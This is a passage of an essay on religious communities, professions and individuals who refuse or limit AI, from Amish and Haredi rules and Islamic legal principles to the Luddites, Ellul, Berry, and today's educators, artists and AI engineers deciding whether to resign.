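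Better models could remove some of the rabbis' objections to AI, but not all of them. Mann (2026), a rabbi in Jerusalem, finds AI impressive at following Talmudic logic but "totally unreliable" on Jewish law, because it invents sources and misses parts of the question. The Lakewood rabbis would object even if AI made no such mistakes, because they value *ameilut*, or toil, in studying the Torah. One told Keene that a man should open the book and find his own question and answer, because the process is part of what makes study holy. For him, better answers from AI would only make it more tempting to skip the work.

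Other Orthodox Jews want to use AI carefully. Student (2026), a rabbi, argues that communities that will not accept a ban must teach children to write with AI without letting it write for them. In 2025 representatives of Chabad, a Hasidic movement known for outreach, proposed a chatbot that draws on rabbinic literature. Its developer, Moshe Koppel, says it is for learning and should not replace a rabbi, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026).

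### Blocking the means to harm in Islamic law

Rabbis use the word "fence" for an extra rule that keeps people well away from a sin. Muslim jurists have a similar idea, *sadd al-dhara'i'* (blocking the means), which allows them to forbid a lawful act because it leads to something unlawful. They often cite Quran 6:108, which tells believers not to insult other people's gods, in case those people insult God in return.

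It is hard to decide how likely the harm has to be. Al-Qarafi, a jurist in thirteenth-century Egypt, wrote that everyone agreed that nobody may dig a well in a public road, because people will fall in, and that farmers may grow grapes, although somebody might make wine. Jurists disagreed about cases in between, such as certain sales on credit that could disguise a loan at interest.

Among AI products, an app built to make fake nude pictures of real people is like the well in the road, and a program that reads X-rays is like the grapes. A chatbot that acts as a friend to teenagers falls in between. A jurist would want to know how many teenagers it harms, and might forbid it for children but allow it for adults.

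The schools of Islamic law differ on how widely to apply the principle of blocking the means to harm (sadd al-dhara'i). Maliki and Hanbali jurists use it widely, while Shafi'i jurists are warier of it. Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century scholar in Spain, rejected it because it forbids on suspicion what God has allowed. Al-Qarafi argued that people should also open the means to good things. By that reasoning, if saving lives is a duty, developing an AI that finds new medicines might be one too. This makes the principle more balanced than the strong precautionary principle, but a jurist still has to weigh one risk against another.

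In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), the legal scholar Ezieddin Elmahjub finds the same range of opinion about AI in general. Muslims judge new questions partly by *maslaha*, the common good. Some jurists understand it as welfare, which can justify building AI for its benefits, while others understand it as duty, which can rule out a use of AI even if it is beneficial. Sunni Islam has no central religious authority, so a fatwa (a scholar's legal opinion) persuades only those who trust the scholar. In August 2025, Egypt's fatwa authority held an international conference on training muftis, the scholars who issue fatwas, for an age of AI.

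### Protestant appeals to the makers of AI

Most Protestants have neither a pope nor a binding code like the Amish Ordnung, so their statements on AI are mainly attempts to persuade. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, resolved that Christians should help shape AI before it changed their churches. The resolution did not forbid members to use AI.

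In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to President Trump. They wanted AI that cures diseases but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. They also asked for an advisory body to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Moore later signed the superintelligence statement.

Amish and Haredi rules govern how members live with a technology, whereas Moore and Rodriguez wanted the government to influence what companies build. A congregation needs no government help to keep chatbots out of Sunday school, but it cannot stop a company from training a superintelligence.

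### Boyd's case for Amistics

The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word "Amistics" in *Seveneves* (2015) for the choices a culture makes about which technologies to adopt. In *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis, Brian Boyd argues that people outside Amish country should make such choices deliberately. He thinks most debates about technology begin after a device has spread and focus on limiting the damage. He argues that a community should first decide how it wants to live, then ask which tools would help.

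Boyd objects to universal answers about AI because they hide who is giving them. OpenAI says its duty is to humanity, but humanity has never agreed on what a good life is. He tests this objection against the best attempt at a universal answer he knows of, an experiment by the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that OpenAI funded. A chatbot asked 500 people how it should answer contentious moral questions, then asked follow-up questions until it identified the values behind their replies. Participants then voted on which value was wiser in a given situation. Afterward, 89% agreed that the process had represented their preferred value fairly, even if it had not been voted the wisest.

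Boyd admires this but thinks it leaves power with whoever frames the options. In one of the institute's examples, a parent says a boy hates his Ritalin and is bored at school. The chatbot suggests talking to the doctor and asking the boy what a good school day looks like. Boyd might have told the parent to take the boy out of school altogether, and he doubts OpenAI would ever let its product give that advice.

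He therefore wants churches, schools and groups of friends to make decisions at a level between the individual and the whole world. Parents find it easier to refuse a child a phone when the child's friends don't have one either. He also suggests that researchers build several AIs, each drawing on one moral tradition. Chabad's chatbot is a modest step in that direction.

Boyd's objection works well for questions about how to live, but less well against people who say that AI might kill everyone. He complains that the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to "Shut it down" stopped communities from considering what they want from AI. But if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, every community faces the same danger, whatever it wants from AI. Boyd himself calls for a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which would apply to every community. He also accepts that communities cannot settle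 some decisions, such as how a chatbot available to almost everyone should reason about values.

Amistics also needs a community. In a 2017 post about AI ethics on his blog The Frailest Thing, the critic L. M. Sacasas complained that people who say "we" must decide about technology rarely belong to any group that could. An Amish district can decide because its members already worship together, help one another and have promised to obey. Families on an ordinary street have few such ties. Boyd thinks people should build communities with these ties, which is reasonable but slow, and a group that forms only to limit screen time may not last.

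### Opting out of a danger that others create

A community can protect what depends mainly on its own members, such as whether families talk at dinner, though even this is getting harder. Aaron Teitelbaum, the Satmar leader who gave the May address, said the solution to computers and smartphones had been to keep them out of the home, but "this time there is no such solution," according to Israel National News. He was exaggerating a little, since Israel's committee blocks numbers. It can do so because many Haredim buy phones together, which gives them influence that a single parent lacks.

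Outside competition is a harder problem. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in Holmes County, says he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. He was talking about technology in general, but going without AI could also force him to close if rival metalworkers use it to bid for contracts more cheaply. His church could still forbid it and accept that members will earn less. The Amish have accepted such losses before, though a district with many failing businesses would struggle to keep its young people nearby.

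A community that opts out of AI is no better protected from an AI catastrophe than a person who opts out alone. The Amish procedure also depends on watching other people's mistakes. This worked for the car because the neighbours who adopted it were still there to watch, but no community could watch its neighbours try an uncontrollable superintelligence before deciding whether to accept it.

A community that has kept its own skills would cope better than most if AI systems merely failed, because its members could still farm, build and do accounts without them. To guard against anything worse, its members have to act as citizens and support laws that also bind outsiders, as Moore and Rodriguez did. A "live and let live" arrangement between communities therefore cannot cover the building of frontier AI, though this does not make Amistics pointless.

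### What happens to members who disagree

An Amish woman who disagrees with a rule can argue and vote against it. If she loses and breaks it, the church can excommunicate her, and other members may then shun her. The Amish defend this by pointing out that people join as adults, knowing what they promise. Those who never join have not broken a vow. Eli Yoder told Richland Source that the elders caught him riding a bicycle shortly before his baptism and refused to baptise him, and that he left at 18.

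Whole groups can also leave. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *New Order Amish*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, bishops in Lancaster County barred four districts from communion in 1964 for allowing modern machinery, and two years later about thirty families threatened with excommunication organised their own service. They remained Amish and kept their machines. This is better than silence or exile, but it requires enough dissenters to form a church.

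The vow that Amish adults take when they join the church is less voluntary than it appears. Amish children usually leave school after eighth grade, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972, so a young adult who refuses to join has fewer ways to earn a living outside the community. Most join, and it is hard to tell how many would have refused if they had a high school diploma and somewhere else to go.

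Haredi members have less say because senior rabbis, all of them men, make the rules. In May Teitelbaum told his followers that anyone who knows of an AI user must report that person to their institution's administration. Under an earlier Satmar rule, staff who kept a forbidden phone would lose their jobs, and women could not have a smartphone at all, according to Israel National News. A teacher who breaks such a rule risks her income and friendships as well as an argument with her rabbi.

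AI makes it possible for some people to leave insular religious communities. Malki, a 21-year-old who grew up in an insular Hasidic community in Israel, told Spiriton that she had been too frightened to contact the organisations that help people leave. She asked a chatbot about work, relationships and how to tell her parents. A rabbi could fairly say that her case confirms his warning, since AI did weaken the community's hold on her. But a rule that keeps adults in the community by keeping them ignorant is much harder to defend than one they would still choose after hearing the alternatives.

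Many others stay and quietly ignore the rules. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly, and two-thirds asked it about Jewish law. People who answer such surveys are probably online more than their neighbours, so the true figures may be much lower. Still, a columnist in the Haredi newspaper Yated Ne'eman reports that rabbis now hear questions that begin "Rebbi, ChatGPT says…" Leaders who cannot see who is keeping a rule can ask members to inform on one another, as Teitelbaum did, or choose a milder rule that more members will keep willingly, as the rabbis did with the internet after 2012.

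## Individuals and professions that refuse to use or build AI

People who refuse AI without the support of a religious community will probably soon be called Luddites. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817, and their objections were much more specific than the insult implies.

### What the Luddites broke, and why

The attacks began in the Nottinghamshire stocking trade. In February 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops and took the jack-wires, which a knitting frame needs to work, but damaged nothing. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in local churches. The employers could have them back if they paid fair prices in cash instead of goods, hired only workers who had served an apprenticeship, and stopped using larger frames to make low-quality stockings. The employers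 refused, and in March the knitters destroyed about 60 frames in one night.

These Luddites earned their living on knitting frames, a technology about two centuries old, so they can hardly have hated machines as such. In November they forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell and smashed all his wide frames but left the standard ones alone. Wide frames let employers replace men with lower-paid women, a grievance that modern admirers of the Luddites tend to leave out.

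The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers without a strong union could pressure an employer by threatening his property. But some Luddites objected to the machines themselves. Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed finished cloth by hand, destroyed the shearing frames that were taking over their work, and Lancashire crowds attacked power looms.

In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Griffin thinks that harsh repression, together with factories too mechanised for rioters to stop, effectively ended organised machine-breaking in the clothing trades. Earlier riots had sometimes delayed the adoption of machines. In Somerset, protests in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of widespread use until the end of the 1780s.

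Richard Jones, then a research student at Cambridge, argued that the Luddites did not represent the working class. They were skilled craftsmen whom old laws had protected, he told the University of Cambridge (2012), and never numbered more than a couple of thousand in an industry that employed a million. Unskilled workers had already lost jobs to machines and had little reason to join. Many people who publicly refuse AI today are also skilled workers with a profession to protect, such as illustrators and professors. Their complaints may still be valid, but they may not speak for everyone whose job is at risk.

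People who later took up the Luddite name wanted much more than the knitters of Arnold, who only wanted better terms for using their frames. In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes towards a "neo-Luddite" manifesto, in which she proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and genetic engineering technologies. Neo-Luddites also had to distance themselves from Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Some of them met at a Quaker meeting house in Ohio in April 1996, the month of his arrest, and rejected violence.

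### Ellul, Illich and Berry on limiting oneself

The French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul thought that modern societies had come to seek the most efficient method in everything, from farming to education. He called this "technique". He wanted Christians to defy the idea that people will do whatever is technically possible, which he called Gabor's law after the physicist Dennis Gabor. His alternative was "non-power", which means choosing not to do something one is able to do. A company that deletes a model able to design viruses practises non-power, but a country with no chips to train such a model does not, because it lacks the ability in the first place.

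*Theology of Technique* (Rognon, 2024) gives everyday examples of non-power, such as driving more slowly than the car allows or declining to compete with colleagues. Ellul's model was Jesus, who did not call on angels to save him from arrest. Ellul admitted that non-power "is not efficient" but thought this was its strength. Someone who defends restraint by proving that it works has already accepted efficiency as the measure of what is good.

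The objection that one person's refusal makes no difference therefore does not refute Ellul's position. But a government that has to protect its citizens cannot ignore whether restraint works, so non-power suits individuals better than states. Ellul also made individual refusal look rather hopeless. In a 1983 essay quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* (2018), he wrote that "particular choices no longer have much significance", because the problem is the whole system.

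According to a critical essay in The New Atlantis, Ellul gave readers few examples of how to live, and his own life offers a better example. After losing his university post during the Nazi occupation, he grew potatoes near the line that divided France and supplied people with forged identity cards so they could cross it. This help did not end the occupation, but it mattered a great deal to the people who got across.

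Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, argues in *Tools For Conviviality* (1973) that people need tools to work with, instead of tools that "work" for them. The blogger ayjay quotes his test for a good tool, which is that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. A summary by imrinahru, in *Ivan Illich (1989) — Tools for Conviviality*, adds that one person's use must not restrict another's, and that nobody should be obliged to use the tool. Illich thought the public telephone passed, since anyone with a coin could say what they liked to whomever they liked. He judged it by the freedom it gave a person, whereas the Amish took telephones out of their homes because they were concerned about the effect on families.

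A chatbot passes most of this test because it is easy to use, cheap or free, and suitable for almost any purpose. It fails when an employer requires staff to use it, or when so many applicants polish their letters with AI that an unaided letter looks careless. An agent that does a whole job alone is also the kind of tool Illich warned about. He wanted communities to limit their tools through politics, in temporary agreements that they would keep adjusting. He did not expect people to solve the problem by abstaining privately.

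The Kentucky farmer and writer Wendell Berry published a stricter test in his 1987 essay *Why I Am Not Going to Buy a Computer*. He wrote with a pencil or pen, in daylight, and his wife typed his work on a 1956 typewriter and marked what she thought was wrong. He did not want his writing to depend on strip-mined coal, or to lose his wife as his best critic, and he did not believe a computer would help him write better. The table applies his nine standards to a novelist who is thinking of using a chatbot in place of the friend who reads her drafts.

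| The new tool should | The chatbot |
|---|---|
| Be cheaper | Fails against a friend who reads for nothing |
| Be at least as small in scale | Fails, because it runs in a data centre |
| Do clearly and demonstrably better work | Unclear. It catches more misspellings, but the friend may know better what the novelist is trying to say |
| Use less energy | Fails, since the friend has to eat anyway |
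| Use solar energy if possible, such as the body's | Passes only if the data centre runs on solar power |
| Be repairable by a person of ordinary intelligence with the right tools | Fails. Even its makers only partly understand it |
| Be for sale and repairable as near home as possible | Fails |
| Come from a small, privately owned shop that will take it back for repair | Fails |
| Not replace or disrupt anything good, including family and community relationships | Fails if the friend stops reading the drafts |

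A dishwasher would fail many of these standards too. When *Harper's* reprinted the essay, one reader, Nathaniel Borenstein, wrote that the quill pen was the clear winner under Berry's rules. But Berry offered the standards only for his own work. Other people might find the third and ninth most useful. These require that a tool really do the job better and that it not damage something good.

Wendell Berry wrote that if someone used a computer to write something demonstrably better than Dante's work, he would speak of computers more respectfully but still not buy one. He still had not bought one three decades later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Wendell Berry is still not going to buy a computer*.

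The sharpest letters to *Harper's* were about Berry's wife. Gordon Inkeles described "Wife" as a low-tech energy-saving device that met all of Berry's standards. Toby Koosman thought computers would free spouses from unpaid typing. Berry replied that his wife might do the work because she liked it, and that these readers were insulting a woman they did not know. That is a reasonable defence of his marriage, but refusing a technology can still create work for someone else. For example, a professor who will not let AI mark essays may pass the extra marking to a badly paid assistant.

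### Who refuses AI now

In October 2025 Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, told comic-shop owners in New York that DC would not support AI-generated stories or art. "Not now. Not ever," Lee (2025) said, as long as he and the general manager, Anne DePies, were in charge. The refusal lasts only as long as they keep their jobs, and DC's parent media company could replace them. It also covers only stories and art, so DC could still use AI for other work, such as accounting.

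Lee was not alarmed about AI, which he listed with killer bees, the Y2K bug and other threats that had failed to live up to the headlines. He refused to use it because he believed that art comes from human feeling and effort, and that readers can tell. There is also a commercial reason, since a publisher whose customers dislike AI can profit from promising to avoid it. The A.V. Club's *DC Comics declares it will never use generative AI* notes that fans had already accused DC of using AI in some special covers.

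Teachers have made more detailed commitments. *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025) lists eight. The signatories pledge, among other things, not to use generative AI to mark work or design courses, not to rewrite a curriculum to include it for the sake of "AI literacy", and to respect students who refuse it. Some critics took the letter as an attempt to ban AI. In *The Right to Resist*, Furze (2025) replies that the signatories mainly say what they themselves will not do.

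Others want institutions to act. *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), written by Dutch academics, asks their universities to reconsider financial ties with AI companies. *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools*, written by campaigners, seeks a moratorium on products that affect schoolchildren, so that parents, teachers and legislators have time to study them. *Refusing Educational Technology* (Shah et al., 2026) argues that people in education, even critics, start out optimistic about new devices and seldom treat refusal as a legitimate response. It recommends "robust caution with a readiness to refuse". Under this approach, sellers must show that a product is good, and good products can still be adopted.

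Engineers can refuse to build AI as well as to use it. Some leave the industry, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. Others keep their jobs but turn down particular work, as nine Google engineers did in 2018 when they declined to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military contracts.

### How common refusal is, and what it has changed

Nobody has a good count of the people who refuse AI. Surveys usually measure who uses it, and people who don't may have no need for it. In early 2025, for example, the Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, but most of the rest were probably not refusing on principle.

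Few people publicly pledge to avoid AI, but many more disapprove of it. The educators' letter appealed to teachers all over the world but had only 1,189 signatures on 29 November 2025, according to a copy from that day, and 1,467 about a year later. In the summer of 2025 the College Board surveyed more than 3,000 American faculty members, and 45% had a negative view of AI in higher education.

Small numbers of people have sometimes changed a company's policy. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. But it dropped that promise in February 2025, and the protest probably did little to slow the Pentagon, because other contractors carried on with Maven.

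Hollywood's screenwriters won firmer terms after a 148-day strike in 2023, partly over AI. Their contract barred studios from making writers use AI. The writers did not ask for a ban, and they could still use AI if the studio agreed. Like the Arnold knitters, they bargained over how employers would use a technology, but they had a legal union, and the studios needed their scripts.

It is much harder to find a case where people changed an AI product just by privately not using it. A company can see that a customer has cancelled but may not know whether she objected to the training data or found the product too expensive.

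### Four reasons for refusing, and when each fails

People can refuse AI to protect their own skills and attention. Kane, a teacher interviewed in Education Week's *‘It Will Stunt My Growth as a Teacher’* (2025), has the years of experience needed to judge teaching materials made by AI, but he worries that relying on it would stop him from improving. He still uses it to write maths word problems, so he practises restraint rather than complete refusal.

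There is some evidence that skills fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before they started using AI, and in 22% of the examinations they later did without it. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

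Preserving a skill is a reason to refuse AI whatever anyone else does, unless the skill is not worth keeping or refusing harms someone else. If a doctor finds more growths with AI than without it, she should not refuse it just to stay in practice. She could instead do some examinations without AI during training, where another doctor checks the result.

Another aim is to avoid complicity, which means not taking part in a wrong, whether or not refusing stops it. Berry did not expect to close a coal mine by writing with a pencil. The educators similarly object to exploited labour and to the use of artists' work without permission. A reader, Bradley Johnson, accused Berry of inconsistency for publishing in a magazine that carried an oil company's advertisements. Berry answered that he had never claimed to be free of harmful technology and only wanted to limit his part in it. He was right that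 doing less wrong is better, even for someone who cannot avoid it entirely.

The complicity argument applies only as long as the wrong continues. An illustrator who objects only to stolen training images would have no such objection to a model whose makers had paid for every picture. The educators write about generative AI "in its current form", which suggests that some of them might accept a better one. However, they also say they cannot endorse the automation of intellectual and creative labour, an objection that licence fees would not address.

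Refusal as protest is meant to change what other people do. It needs an audience, a clear demand, and a target that loses money or staff until it meets the demand. The Hollywood writers had all three, but someone who quietly deletes a chatbot from their phone has none, so their protest fails even if their complaint is just. They can still tell the company why they left, or join a group that will.

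People can also refuse out of solidarity with those whom AI harms. A novelist might reject an AI-generated cover because illustrators are losing work, but this helps them only if she then pays an illustrator rather than using a free photograph. Solidarity also goes wrong when people assume they know what others want. A blind reader may welcome an AI that describes pictures and object if a library refuses it on her behalf.

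### The case against abstinence

Cristopher Moore of the Santa Fe Institute and Brandon Ogbunu of Yale made the best-known case against refusal in *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*, published in Undark in January 2026. They admire the Luddites and want people to have more control over AI, but they think simply refusing to use it leaves people ignorant of its strengths and weaknesses, and therefore easy to manipulate. They compare refusal to abstinence-only sex education, which does not reduce teenage pregnancy and may increase it. They also argue that privileged students already use AI for help with college essays and languages, so telling poorer communities to abstain would deny them the same help.

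The comparison with sex education is a good objection to someone who wants everyone else to abstain from AI, but a weaker one to Berry or Lee, who made promises about their own work. A person can also learn about AI without relying on it. For example, a union official who never uses a chatbot can still read audits of hiring software and negotiate over it.

Moore and Ogbunu have a stronger case against some commitments in the educators' letter. A teacher who keeps AI out of the curriculum decides for her pupils as well as herself. Children with well-informed parents will learn at home that chatbots invent sources, but others may not. A teacher who refuses to use AI can still spend a lesson on how it works and where it fails. This would meet most of the objection in Undark without requiring her to plan lessons with a chatbot. Moore and Ogbunu also want communities to help decide "if" to use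 AI, so they accept that some will choose not to.

Refusing AI is harder for some people than for others. The president of DC Comics can refuse it and keep his job, but a call-centre worker whose manager requires it may not be able to. In a 2025 survey by the American Association of University Professors, 15% of faculty members said they had to use AI in their courses. Someone who writes in a second language may also lose more by refusing than a native speaker would, because AI is useful for translating and editing.

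Refusers can reply that this is a reason to protect the right to refuse. In March 2026 the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of American writing teachers, resolved that students and teachers should be free to decline generative AI. A rule like this helps an untenured lecturer more than a famous professor, who could probably have refused anyway. But it cannot protect a freelance translator whose clients choose someone cheaper. She would need a better contract or another source of income.

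### Staying or resigning

Many people who fear AI continue to work at the companies building it, as Evan Hubinger has at Anthropic. They argue that somebody will train the next model anyway, and that it will be safer if careful people test it. If everyone with doubts resigned, the remaining staff would have fewer doubts. Employees can also notice problems that outsiders never see, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 of them used their position to ask for ways to slow AI down.

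Those who leave reply that a company also gains from having worried people on its staff, because they make it look responsible and their skill helps it stay ahead. Salaries and shares may also affect how employees who stay judge the good they are doing. Someone who leaves can criticise the company openly unless a contract forbids it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would stop enforcing them. His refusal made it easier for other former employees to speak.

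Neither leaving a project nor staying to object has a good record of stopping a determined government. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, once he learned that Germany was not going to build an atomic bomb, but the work continued. Leo Szilard stayed, and in July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing. Rotblat had more influence later, through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control.

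Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that researchers who resist military uses of their work risk their careers, while less scrupulous competitors gain. They think individuals should not have to bear this burden alone. They propose that universities and other institutions set up committees that can veto the transfer or deployment of research under conditions agreed in advance, with appeals and protection from retaliation. People from the communities most at risk would share the decision. An engineer could then object without having to resign. This would work better inside one institution than across an industry, because a rival without a committee could still take the contract.

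An engineer deciding whether to stay at an AI company should ask what she could change in her job and what would make her leave. A safety tester who can delay a release has a good reason to stay if managers sometimes listen to her. Someone who mainly makes the next model more powerful has a weaker reason, however worried she is. If an engineer wrote down in advance what would make her resign and showed it to a friend outside the company, it would be harder for her to keep finding reasons to stay another year.
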